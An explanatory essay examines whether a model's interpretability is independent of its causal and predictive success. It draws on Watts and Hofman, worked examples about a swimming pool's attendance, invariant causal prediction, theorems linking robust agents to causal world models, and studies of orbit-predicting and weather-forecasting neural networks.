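# Whether a Model's Interpretability Is Independent of Its Causal and Predictive Success

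## The claim and the terms it uses

A model is a rule that takes some facts about a situation and returns a statement about others. A formula for how long a stone takes to fall is a model, and so is a neural network that estimates the price of a house from its address and floor area. People want a model to predict cases that nobody has seen yet, and to capture causes, so that it gives the right answer about what would happen if somebody intervened. They also want it to be interpretable. A model is interpretable if people can make sense of it, and opaque otherwise.

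The sociologist Duncan Watts, Jake Hofman of Microsoft Research and several colleagues have argued that whether people can make sense of a model is a separate question from whether it predicts new situations or captures causes. On their view, a model that nobody can make sense of need not be missing something about the world. Quantum mechanics in the 1920s is a natural test case, since its predictions held up while many physicists could not picture what it described. The argument comes from social science, but the same question arises for human explanations of neural networks, where the thing being explained is itself a model.

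### Where the claim comes from

The argument began as a criticism of sociology. Watts (2014), in *Common sense and sociological explanations*, argued that sociologists rely on common sense more than they realise when they explain people's actions, and that many of their explanations "conflate understandability with causality". In his slides *Prediction, Causation, and Interpretation in Social Science*, Watts traces the habit to Max Weber, a founder of the discipline, who defined sociology as the interpretive understanding of social action "and thereby" a causal explanation of it. But a causal explanation is a claim about what would have happened to Y had X been different, so researchers can state it in advance and score it for accuracy. If an account only has to make sense of a known outcome, researchers can write it afterwards, and readers then judge it by its plausibility.

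Three years later, in the *Science* essay *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) addressed an objection that they said almost always meets calls for more prediction in social science. The objection is that pursuing accuracy leads to complex, uninterpretable models that generalise poorly and offer little insight. They granted it some merit, because the best-performing models often are complex, but gave three reasons for thinking that accuracy need not be at odds with insight into mechanisms. One is that simple models do not necessarily generalise better than complex ones. Another is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may be milder than people once thought, since researchers can first find a model that predicts well and then search for a simpler version of it.

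The third reason matters most for the claim. According to Hofman and colleagues, people use "understanding" both for the subjective feeling of having made sense of something and for having successfully accounted for observed regularities. A person may have the feeling, which can be called felt understanding, whether or not they have got anything right. Hofman and colleagues wrote of the two notions that "neither one necessarily implies the other". People can make sense, after the event, of things they could not have predicted, and they can make successful predictions that nobody can interpret. The essay adds that science gives no basis for privileging either kind of understanding, though individuals may prefer one.

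That passage contrasts interpretation with prediction and does not address causation. The causal part of the claim comes from Watts's 2014 article and from the slides, where he distinguishes explanations that satisfy from explanations that are causal and repeats that neither implies the other. Together, these sources give the full claim that interpretability is independent of both causal and predictive success. Physicists have made a similar distinction. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats interpretability as a user's ability to compute, approximate or describe a model, and calls the ease of doing so "orthogonal to the scientific content of the model". This notion is narrower than Watts's and closer to the length of a model's description than to a feeling of insight, so the two views agree only in part.

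### Prediction, intervention and causal structure

Suppose the manager of an outdoor swimming pool wants to predict attendance. She fits a model to two summers of records of attendance, temperature, day of the week and ticket price. The training distribution is how often each combination of values occurs in those records. For example, hot Saturdays at full price occur often, and cold Tuesdays at half price never do. If she tests the model on days from the same two summers that she held back from the fitting, she is testing prediction within the training distribution. If she uses it for a pool in another country, or for a summer after a rival has opened nearby, she needs out-of-distribution prediction, which means predicting correctly when the data come from a different source or setting than the data used to fit the model.

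An intervention sets a variable from outside, as in an experiment, whereas an observer only records the value it happens to take. The number of cars in the pool's car park at noon predicts attendance extremely well, but the manager will not attract swimmers by filling the spaces with her staff's cars. Statisticians write p(y | x) for the probability of an outcome y among cases where x happens to hold, and p(y | do(x)) for its probability when somebody sets x. *Everything Is Prediction* observes that predictive accuracy alone does not get a researcher from the first quantity to the second without further assumptions that are not themselves predictive, and that a variable may predict well precisely because it is a consequence of the outcome. The number of cars predicts attendance for this reason. The causal structure of a situation consists of the facts about which variables would change, and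 how, if others were intervened on. A model captures that structure to the extent that it gets those facts right.

Performance can drop a lot outside the training distribution. *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (2026) gives a simulated engineering example, using models of how a material under load responds to its climate. Models built from observational data had a mean error of 3.6% in a climate like those in the data. In a hot and humid climate, which did not fit the pattern in the data, the mean error was 16.9% and the worst was 41.5%. The models had treated an effect of moisture as an effect of temperature. They were also sparse, meaning restricted to a few connections between variables, but this explains little of the failure. With all 13 connections active, the mean error in the hot and humid climate was still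 13.9%.

Predictive success comes in degrees and depends on the measure. Hofman, Sharma and Watts used a single model to predict how widely a Twitter post will spread, based only on the past performance of the person who started it. They ran it on one month of posts under many defensible choices of task and metric. From the results, one researcher could have reported that the predictions were "extremely accurate", and another that 60% of the variance remained unexplained. Hofman and colleagues also point out that when an outcome depends mostly on luck, even a perfect predictor does hardly better than guessing the average every time. A low score may therefore be due more to the unpredictability of the outcome than to flaws in the model, so a fair assessment compares the model's score with the best possible score.

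"Interpretable" is the loosest of the terms. As a first approximation, *GFGE* (2026), a paper on methods for explaining AI systems, defines interpretability as how far an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from a model, event or account. Interpretability in this sense can depend on the observer, since two people can take different things from the same display. Another much-quoted definition, which *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) discusses, is "the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision". The decision is the model's output, so its cause lies in the model and not in the world. A bank clerk may understand why a scoring formula turned an applicant down and still know nothing about what makes people default. Other definitions, such as those listed in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), require that a person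 can contemplate the whole model at once, or that its parts allow targeted changes. For now, a model counts as interpretable if a person can follow how it gets from its inputs to its outputs and make sense of what they find.

### Four kinds of modelling

*Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (Hofman, Watts and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) sorts research along two dimensions. The first is how explanatory the work is, meaning how far it tries to identify and estimate causal effects. The second is how much attention it gives to testing predictions of outcomes. The blog post *two cultures* (2024) summarises the four resulting kinds of modelling, which the swimming pool example will illustrate.

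Descriptive modelling scores low on both dimensions. The manager calculates the average attendance for each month of last year, without estimating any effects or forecasting anything.

In explanatory modelling she would vary the ticket price at random from day to day and estimate how a lower price affects attendance. She might get that effect exactly right and still have little idea how many people will come on Saturday. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) had earlier defined explanatory modelling as the use of statistical models to test causal explanations, and noted that researchers mostly do this by fitting models of association to observational data. A study can therefore be called explanatory because of its aim and still get the causes wrong.

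Predictive modelling forecasts Saturday's attendance from the weather report and the day of the week. It doesn't require knowing what causes attendance to change, and it works as long as next Saturday resembles the Saturdays in the records. According to *The Integration of Explanation and Prediction in Behavioral Science*, the patterns found by the predictive tradition may not reflect causal structure or hold when conditions change, while the explanatory tradition tends to establish that a factor has an effect, but not how large that effect is or how factors combine.

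Integrative modelling attempts both. The manager would have to forecast next summer's attendance if she cut the price and a rival opened nearby, a combination that occurred in neither of her two summers. The purpose is to generalise out of distribution, whether conditions change naturally or through a deliberate intervention such as a new policy. *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, a summary from the Penn CSS Lab, which Watts directs, describes such work as rare in the field. The 2021 paper urges social scientists to do more of it.

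Neither axis concerns interpretability. The manager could do any of the four jobs with a short formula or a neural network of a million parameters, and the job would keep its place in the scheme. This does not prove that interpretability is independent of success, since the axes classify research by its focus, not by how well it turns out. But it does mean that we can define causal and predictive work without mentioning whether anyone can understand the result.

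### Logical independence

Two properties A and B are logically independent when all four combinations are possible: A with B, A without B, B without A, and neither. This is slightly stronger than saying that neither property implies the other, which guarantees only the two mixed cases. The other two cases are easy to support. Hofman, Sharma and Watts themselves thought that a model might predict close to optimally and also give insight into mechanisms, and models that are both unintelligible and useless are not hard to build.

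The claim involves three properties of a model: whether it captures causal structure, whether it predicts outcomes well, and whether it is interpretable. The claim is that, for every possible combination of the first two, a model may be interpretable or opaque. The table gives an everyday example of each.

| Captures causes? | Predicts outcomes well? | Interpretable example | Opaque example |
|---|---|---|---|
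| Yes | Yes | Twice as much water in the kettle takes about twice as long to boil | A weather service's simulation of the atmosphere, with far too many steps for anyone to follow |
| Yes | No | A second lottery ticket doubles the chance of winning | A shop's neural network that has learned the average effect of a discount from random trials, but cannot tell which customer will buy |
| No | Yes | "Jane will be at her usual spot today" | The neural network in a phone keyboard that guesses the next word |
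| No | No | "My team loses whenever I watch" | A neural network fitted to past lottery draws |

The example of Jane comes from Hofman and colleagues, who cite a study of 50,000 mobile phone users, which found that in any given hour, people were in their most-visited location 70% of the time. The rule predicts fairly well but doesn't identify what would make Jane go somewhere else, and it would fail on the day she changed jobs. The lottery ticket example is the reverse, because the causal claim about the odds is correct but the buyer still loses nearly every time.

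Some entries are open to dispute. A meteorologist might object that the weather simulation is perfectly intelligible, because she knows which physical equations it uses and why. But she cannot run through the steps in her head. Weather simulations are not unusual in this respect. According to *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, even the best experts cannot predict most of the outcomes of most modern scientific models without a computer. Whether such a model is opaque depends on what "opaque" means, and the truth of the claim may depend on that too.

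Logical independence is a weak relation. One clear example of each combination of properties establishes it, and anyone who denies it has to show that some combination is impossible. Statistical independence is different because it concerns how often properties occur together. Suppose that 60 of 100 models are interpretable and 40 are opaque, and that 50 of the interpretable models and 10 of the opaque ones predict well. All four combinations occur, so interpretability and predictive success are logically independent. But they are statistically dependent, so someone choosing from these models has good reason to pick an interpretable one, which has a five-in-six chance of predicting well, compared with one in four for an opaque one.

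### What the claim does not include

Logical independence therefore doesn't settle whether interpretable models tend to do better or worse in practice. That is an empirical question, and opinion on it is divided. The statistician Leo Breiman held in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction, which he called the Occam dilemma. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) disputes that there is any such trade-off in general, provided that "simple" models include well-optimised decision trees and generalised additive models (which add up a separate curve for each input) as well as straight-line fits. In sociology, Watts expects explanations to satisfy intuition less as they become more scientific, while the sociologists Catherine Turco and Ezra Zuckerman expect the most rigorous explanations to be the most satisfying as well.

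The claim is compatible with valuing interpretability. In a reply to Turco and Zuckerman, Watts denied that interpretable explanations are less likely to be valid, all else being equal, and wrote that he would prefer the more interpretable of two explanations with equal causal validity and predictive power. He also regards imagining oneself in another person's place as indispensable for arriving at hypotheses, but he objects to treating the resulting plausibility as a test of whether those hypotheses are true.

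Finally, the claim does not make causal and predictive success independent of each other. Watts, Beck and colleagues write in *Explanation, Prediction, And Causality* that "causal claims necessarily make predictions". The statistician Joshua Loftus (2024) calls causal models, strictly speaking, a subset of predictive models, with extra assumptions that allow more conclusions but also invite more criticism. The lottery ticket example is consistent with this, because the claim about it predicts how often people with two tickets win compared with people who hold one. But a model can predict well within its training distribution without capturing causes at all, and may even predict better as a result. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives a hypothetical example about lung cancer risk in which a non-causal model had lower error than a causally constrained one within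 the training distribution, but higher error outside it.

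## How out-of-distribution prediction and causal structure are connected

Predictive and causal success become harder to separate when conditions change, and how much harder depends on what has changed. If some combinations of the two cannot occur, the claim that interpretability is independent of causal and predictive success does not have to cover those combinations.

### A worked example

Consider the swimming pool again. Let X be the temperature, Y the attendance and Z the number of cars in the car park at noon, each measured as a difference from its average and in suitable units. Temperature has a variance of 1. The other two variables follow these equations:

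- Y = X + U, where U has a variance of 1
- Z = Y + V, where V has a variance of 0.25

X, U and V are independent and normally distributed. Temperature therefore affects attendance, and attendance affects the number of cars.

The manager wants to predict attendance Y from temperature X and the car count Z. Temperature differs from attendance by U, and the car count differs from it by V. The variance of V is a quarter that of U, so the rule with the lowest mean squared error, 0.2X + 0.8Z, gives the count four times as much weight as temperature. Its error is 0.2U − 0.8V, which gives a mean squared error of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. The causal rule predicts that Y will equal X, so its error is U. On days like those in the records, its mean squared error is 1, five times as large.

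Suppose the manager starts closing part of the car park on busy days to make room for the queue, so the car park holds fewer cars on busy days than on quiet ones. The last equation becomes Z = −Y + V. The error of the first rule is now 1.6X + 1.8U − 0.8V, and its mean squared error is 2.56 + 3.24 + 0.16 = 5.96. The causal rule still has a mean squared error of 1. The first rule is now worse than guessing the average every day, which would give a mean squared error of 2.

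The table adds two more changes and two more rules. In one change, the temperature becomes more variable. In the other, somebody sets the number of cars at random, with the same spread as before.

| Prediction for Y | Conditions as in the records | X has variance 4 | Somebody sets Z at random | Z = −Y + V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2X + 0.8Z | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.08 | 5.96 |
| Z | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
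| X (the causal rule) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always the average | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

A more variable summer changes the distribution but doesn't hurt the non-causal rules, because the link between attendance and cars stays the same. The size of a change also matters. If the last equation becomes Z = cY + V, the rule 0.2X + 0.8Z still beats the causal rule for any c between about 0.32 and 1.93. So a model can succeed out of distribution without treating causes correctly, provided that the particular regularities it uses still hold. The causal rule is reliable under a wider range of changes, but it gives the manager a larger error on ordinary days.

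The manager can't tell which of these rules will fail from how easy they are to read. She can work out any of them in her head, and "predict Z" is as short as "predict X", but the error of "predict Z" rises from 0.25 to 8.25 when the car park changes. A causal rule can also be the longer one. If attendance had ten causes, the causal rule would have ten terms, while the rule using the car count would still have one. To find out which rules will fail, she has to know how the variables influence one another or test the rules under changed conditions.

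### Finding causes through stable predictions

The causal rule has the same error in every column, and statisticians can use this kind of stability to look for causes. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) presents a method based on the principle that the distribution of a target, given all its direct causes, stays the same when somebody intervenes on other variables. This may no longer hold if a researcher leaves out some of the causes or replaces them with the target's effects.

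The method requires data from several environments, such as different summers or different experimental treatments. For every subset of the candidate predictors, including the empty one, the researcher tests whether a regression on that subset has the same coefficients and error distribution in every environment. She discards the subsets that fail and selects the variables that appear in all the remaining ones.

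Suppose the pool manager has a large amount of data from one ordinary summer and one with more variable temperatures. The empty subset fails because attendance has also become more variable. The car count alone fails because its best coefficient changes from 0.89 to 0.95. Temperature alone passes. Temperature with the car count also passes, because the rule 0.2X + 0.8Z works equally well in both summers. Only temperature appears in both subsets that pass, so the method correctly identifies it as the cause. If the only difference between the summers had been the closed car park, the empty subset would also have passed, and the method would have identified no cause.

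The method deliberately keeps only the variables that belong to every surviving subset. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then the answer contains only direct causes with probability at least 1 − α. This holds because the complete set of direct causes passes its own test with at least that probability, and when it passes, no variable outside it can belong to every surviving subset. The answer may leave out causes, however, and with data from only one environment it will normally be empty.

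The guarantee holds only if nobody has intervened on the target itself, for instance by letting swimmers in free. In the main version of the method, the target must also be a linear function of its causes plus noise, and the noise must be independent of those causes and have the same distribution in every environment. That version also assumes that no hidden variable influences both the target and its causes. Peters and colleagues describe an extension that allows such variables if the division into environments does not depend on them, but its tests are much harder to compute. The researcher does not need to know which variables differed between the environments, or why.

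The method's ability to identify causes depends on how varied the environments are. Peters and colleagues prove that, for linear systems with normally distributed noise, it finds every direct cause given enough data and a separate intervention on each variable other than the target. For some causal structures, a single intervention on the right cause is enough. Interventions on the target's effects only rule those variables out as causes. The number of subsets is another practical limit, since 20 candidate predictors have more than a million subsets.

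### Why robust decisions require causal knowledge

Researchers can use invariant prediction to get causal knowledge from data. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines whether a system can cope with changed conditions without such knowledge. It proves that if an agent keeps its regret low under a sufficiently large set of distribution shifts, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment. An agent here is anything that makes a decision based on what it observes to achieve an objective, such as a doctor or an image classifier. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best achievable. The reconstruction is exact if the regret is zero. For small regret, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing.

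The agent must cope with a very large set of shifts, consisting of every local intervention on every variable in the environment and every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable independently of the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant to it. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility, which is true of most forecasting but not of steering a ship. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, since otherwise the agent could always make the same decision without having learned anything about the environment. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely tuned cases where a variable changes the spread of outcomes but never their average.

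The proof recovers the causal model by querying the agent's choices. Suppose, as an invented example, that the pool manager must decide whether to open a second ticket booth. Opening it gains 1 on a busy day and loses 1 on a quiet day, and leaving it closed gains nothing. We know these payoffs and want to find p, the probability of a busy day when somebody makes the pool hot. We can't see p, but we can ask the manager what she would do under various conditions.

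1. We tell her that the pool will be hot. She opens the booth, so p must be above one half.
2. We tell her that somebody will force the day to be quiet, by closing the road. She keeps the booth closed.
3. We offer her mixtures, in which the first condition holds with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. The expected gain from opening the booth is q(2p − 1) − (1 − q), which rises steadily with q, so there is one value of q at which she changes her mind.
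4. At that value the expected gain is zero, which means that p = 1/(2q). If she switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.8.

We then repeat the procedure for a cool pool, mixing in days that somebody forces to be busy. If the answer is 0.3 instead of 0.8, we learn that temperature affects attendance, and by how much. Richens and Everitt extend this to other variables, starting with those that affect the utility directly and working backwards until they have the whole causal graph behind the utility. The method doesn't require the manager to describe her beliefs, which she may not be able to do.

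The questioner must already have the list of variables and the utility function. The procedure recovers the causal relations among variables such as temperature and attendance, but it does not discover that these are the right variables. It also shows only that the agent's decisions contain this information, not that the agent stores it in any particular form or consults it.

It also doesn't follow that training will produce such an agent. In the pool example, any number of records of temperature and attendance would fit the hypothesis that attendance affects temperature just as well as the reverse. A learner with only these records can't tell which hypothesis is right, so it isn't guaranteed to handle interventions on both variables. Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to new conditions involves a hidden problem of causal discovery.

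Richens and Everitt address the common worry that opaque models provide competence without understanding. They define understanding here as having learned a causal model of the system, and argue that from a sufficiently capable and robust controller, "we can always extract an interpretable causal model". But a causal graph of ten thousand variables would satisfy the theorem, and nobody could understand it. Even a small graph is useful to people only if they know what its variables stand for. The theorem connects robustness to causal structure, but the extracted model is interpretable only if people can understand it.

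The theorem reduces the number of combinations that the claim has to cover. If predicting well means staying close to the best achievable performance under every shift of the kind described above, then a model that lacks the causal structure can't predict well. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model of all the relevant variables is enough to find decisions with low regret. By this standard, a model has either both causal and predictive success or neither, and it can be interpretable or opaque in each case, so only four of the eight combinations remain. All eight are still possible for the weaker kinds of success that people usually measure, such as accuracy next summer or in one other town.

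### Agents that pursue many goals

A follow-up by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaces changed environments with new goals. The environment stays the same, and the agent can see its full state and alter it through its actions. People can set the agent goals that consist of up to n steps, for instance to reach one state and then another. The agent's success rate must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate for every such goal. Under these conditions, its choices determine the probability P of each transition, meaning the chance that a given action in one state leads to another given state. The error in the recovered probability is at most

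√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and the agent always does as well as possible, we can estimate P to within 0.1 from how it handles goals of 51 steps, and to within 0.05 from goals of 201 steps. An agent with half the best possible success rate would need to handle goals of 101 steps for us to estimate P to within 0.1. So an agent that can handle long sequences of goals must have learned a good deal about how its environment works, even if it often fails.

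Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues show that even if such an agent is perfect, nobody can recover anything about the transition probabilities from its choices. The agent only has to know which action is best, and it can do so without any idea how likely that action is to work.

They also tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This suggests that the result does not depend on uniform competence, at least in small environments. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) starts from agents with uneven competence and seeks guarantees for individual transitions, using only the goals whose success depends on each transition.

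The follow-up recovers less knowledge of causal structure than the earlier theorem does. If temperature and attendance change during the same step, the transition probabilities do not show which affects the other. An agent could therefore achieve any goal in its familiar environment without knowing this, but fail when somebody intervened on one of the two. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals.

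### A network that predicts orbits

Both theorems allow for a system that does one thing extremely well without having learned the law behind it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by examining whether a neural network that learned to predict planetary orbits would learn Newton's laws or only something like Kepler's. Kepler's geometrical rules had predicted the positions of planets very accurately, but only Newton's later laws connected the orbits to forces and applied to other problems.

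They simulated solar systems using Newton's laws and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun every week in half of the sequences and every six months in the rest. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, to predict the next position. The model had 109 million parameters and trained on 10 million sequences. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in position on solar systems it had not seen. These solar systems came from the same simulator, so the model succeeded within its training distribution.

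Vafa and colleagues next tested how the network generalised from a little data on new tasks. Under Newton's laws, an orbit depends entirely on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They created 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of this state, and trained the network further on each. A network that had organised its knowledge around state should give similar answers for similar states. This one often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for nearly identical ones.

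They also trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then used data from 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to the network's predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, none close to Newton's law, which makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. For a comparison model that received the true state as its input, the search found the correct law every time.

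Symbolic regression returns a formula for any data it receives, so the five expressions are better evidence that no single law fitted the predictions than that the network contained five laws. The comparison was also uneven. The comparison model had the masses from the start, while the network got little information about the planet's mass, which it needed, because a light planet's path around a heavy sun hardly depends on that mass. But the lack of information about mass wouldn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, since distance can be calculated directly from the positions.

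The same paper reports a similar result for the board game Othello, which suggests how a network can predict well while capturing little of the underlying structure. Networks trained on game records nearly always proposed legal moves. When the researchers trained one of them further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The network had kept the distinctions that mattered for its original task but had not reliably kept others.

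More data might not help. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the forces failed to emerge even with 20 billion training tokens (a token is one item in a sequence, here a coordinate). It looks for the reason in the network's inductive biases, its tendencies to prefer some patterns over others when the data leave the choice open. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data after researchers built Newton's laws of motion into its design.

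### Weather networks and unseen cyclones

The orbit network failed on a new kind of question. A weather network can fail at its usual task if the weather is more extreme than anything in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by controlling the network's training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example of it.

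The researchers trained separate versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather, on reconstructed weather records from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. For another, they removed every tropical cyclone of Category 3 to 5, the strongest three of the five categories. For others, they removed these storms only over the North Atlantic or only over the western Pacific. They then tested the versions on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

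Sun and colleagues report that all versions of the network were about equally accurate for global weather, so the global scores alone gave no reason to prefer one version to another. But the version trained without strong cyclones from any region could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. It did not extrapolate from the many weaker storms in its training data. Sun and colleagues also found that the network showed promise in learning from strong storms in one region and forecasting them in another. In this experiment, therefore, unfamiliar strength was a greater obstacle than unfamiliar location.

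This failure differs from that of the car park rule, which assumed that the link between attendance and one of its consequences could never change. A model can have the direction of causation right and still predict badly outside the range of its data. For example, the pool manager may know that heat brings in swimmers and extend the trend to 42 degrees, when most people would stay at home. She has captured only part of the causal structure, because she knows that temperature affects attendance but is wrong about how much. The cyclone experiment does not show whether FourCastNet lacked the physical relations altogether or had learned them only for weaker storms.

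Newer networks do well on cyclones in ordinary use. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three networks (GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN) on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models it covers improved on the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts by a larger proportion near cyclones than over the whole globe. The paper evaluates the networks as their developers trained them, without removing strong storms from the training data, so it doesn't repeat the test that FourCastNet failed.

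## Which meanings of "interpretable" make the claim true

Under the working definition, a model is "interpretable" if a person can follow it and make sense of what they find. This combines several things, and a person can have one without the others. They may feel that a model makes sense, be able to work through it by hand, know what each part stands for, foresee what it implies, or use it to answer questions about the world correctly. Whether interpretability is independent of causal and predictive success depends on which of these is meant.

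Under most meanings of "interpretable", it is easy to find interpretable models that are unsuccessful, because a short, clear formula can be wrong. Examples of successful opaque models must be chosen more carefully, because an opponent can often reply that the model is just badly written.

### Three models that are always right

Consider a tiny neural network with one input x. It uses the function relu(z), which is the larger of z and 0:

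f(x) = 0.5·relu(0.8x) + 1.5·relu(0.4x) − 0.5·relu(−1.2x) − relu(−0.4x)

Suppose a display in the swimming pool's office repeats the reading of a temperature sensor outside, and the manager uses this network to predict the display. If the sensor reads 5, the four terms give 2 + 3 − 0 − 0 = 5. If it reads −5, they give 0 + 0 − 3 − 2 = −5. Because f(x) equals x for every x, the network predicts the display correctly whatever anyone does to the sensor. It is opaque only because of how it is written, since "the display shows what the sensor reads" has the same content. Adding terms that cancel out can make any model opaque in this way.

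Suppose a lamp has 20 switches, and an electrician tossed a coin for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of switch positions to decide whether the lamp would be on. A model that holds the complete table gives the right answer whichever switches somebody flips, so it is right under every intervention on the causes. But nobody can grasp the table, and almost certainly no simpler version exists, because there are far more possible tables than short descriptions. Whatever language we choose for the descriptions, fewer than one table in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the table.

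A third model describes a lamp for which the electrician, instead of tossing coins, installs a chip. The chip computes a cryptographic hash of the switch positions and turns the lamp on if the first bit of the result is 1. A cryptographic hash scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to predict any part of the output without running the computation. Cryptographers have tried hard to find a way to predict it and failed, but they have not proved that none exists. The program takes only a page or two of code, but a table of its results would look as random as the coin tosses.

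### Felt understanding

The claim is easiest to establish for felt understanding, because the feeling can change while the model stays the same. Someone may find the network baffling at first and obvious a minute later, once they have added up the terms, though its predictions are the same as before. Someone who plays with the coin-toss lamp for an evening may become convinced that it comes on when most of the switches are up, and may find this theory satisfying even though it is right only about half the time.

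Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, call this feeling the sense of understanding and describe it as a highly fallible indicator of actual understanding. They cite psychological studies in which people often overestimated the detail, coherence and depth of their understanding. The feeling may still carry some information, which is consistent with logical independence.

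### Working through a model and knowing what its parts mean

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued in 2018 that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz 2022) reports that he distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc interpretability, which people get by studying how a trained model's outputs depend on its inputs. His forms of transparency include simulatability (a person can work through the model) and decomposability (each part of the model has a meaning).

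Anyone with a pencil can work through the network. Whether the coin-toss table is simulatable depends on the definition. It would fill about 210 pages at 5,000 digits a page, and a reader could find the entry for any combination of switches in about a minute. The table is therefore simulatable if that means a person can produce any single output, but not if it means a person can hold the whole model in mind at once. Computing a single output of the hash by hand would take many hours. The hash fits the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of epistemic opacity, which Beisbart and Räz also describe. Under that definition, a computation is opaque if it has too many steps for a human to follow in reasonable time.

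All three models are right about everything they cover, so success doesn't guarantee simulatability. Anybody can work through the theory that the lamp is on whenever the first switch is up, but that theory is wrong, so simulatability doesn't guarantee success either. The claim is therefore true for this meaning of "interpretable".

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* argues that Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ or 1 in the same units. With a constant of 1, the law would overestimate every gravitational force by a factor of about 15 billion, but it would have the same form and be just as easy to use. The paper therefore calls ease of use orthogonal to scientific content.

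The paper uses a separate term, explainability, for whether people can connect what they find in a model to existing scientific knowledge. For example, cosmologists describe the density of dark matter halos with short formulas calibrated to simulations. They know how each parameter changes the curve, but they cannot explain why it has that shape. The paper argues that interpretability and explainability are correlated, and that people must interpret at least part of a model before they can explain it.

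Judging the same three models by decomposability gives different results. It's hard to say what the term 0.5·relu(0.8x) stands for in the pool's office, so the network isn't decomposable as written. The coin-toss table is decomposable because every entry has a clear meaning, such as "with only switches 3 and 8 up, the lamp is on". If we reverse every entry, the meanings stay just as clear, but the table is wrong about every combination. The hash consists of simple operations on bits, but its intermediate results don't correspond to anything recognisable. Decomposability is therefore also independent of success. But as the table shows, a person may know what every part of a model means and still not understand the whole.

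This argument assumes that a part has a meaning if people can say what it is supposed to represent. The essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* uses a stricter standard. It argues that interpretability means connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world, and that labels don't establish that connection. Its example is a causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and slippery. Replacing the labels with random strings leaves the mathematical content unchanged but makes the diagram look much less interpretable. According to the essay, a variable labelled "rain" may not reliably track rain, and checking whether it does is as hard for a diagram as for a neural network. A reader objected that size matters too, because five unlabelled quantities are easier to identify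 than 5,000.

If the parts of an interpretable model must correspond to things in the world, then the model has to be right about something. But even on this stricter reading, decomposability does not imply that the model captures how those things affect one another. A diagram could have variables that track rain and wet pavements perfectly and an arrow from wet pavements to rain.

### Foreseeing what a theory implies

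A physicist who uses a theory every day may care more about seeing what it implies than about understanding its parts. The philosopher Henk de Regt defines a theory's intelligibility as the value that scientists attribute to the qualities that make it easier to use. His test, given in De Haro and de Regt's *Interpreting theories without a spacetime* (2018), is whether scientists in a given context can recognise the theory's "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without performing exact calculations. For instance, a physicist can tell from the form of Newton's law that gravity allows closed orbits, without knowing how strong it is. This kind of understanding is close to Werner Heisenberg's proposed redefinition of intuitive understanding for quantum mechanics. Being able to picture what a theory describes often helps, but De Haro and de Regt regard this as only one of several tools.

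The criterion depends on people as well as on theories. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003), de Regt and Dieks hold that the theories that meet it can change over time. Páez's *Axe the X in XAI* quotes an example from de Regt. In the seventeenth century, the accepted view was that a theory of mechanics is intelligible only if bodies act on one another by contact. In the eighteenth century, action at a distance became the paradigm of intelligibility. Newton's law had not become any truer, so its success cannot have depended on whether people found it intelligible. But the two are connected in practice, since de Regt attributes the change to the success of Newton's theory, and scientists have good reason to practise using a theory that works until it becomes easy.

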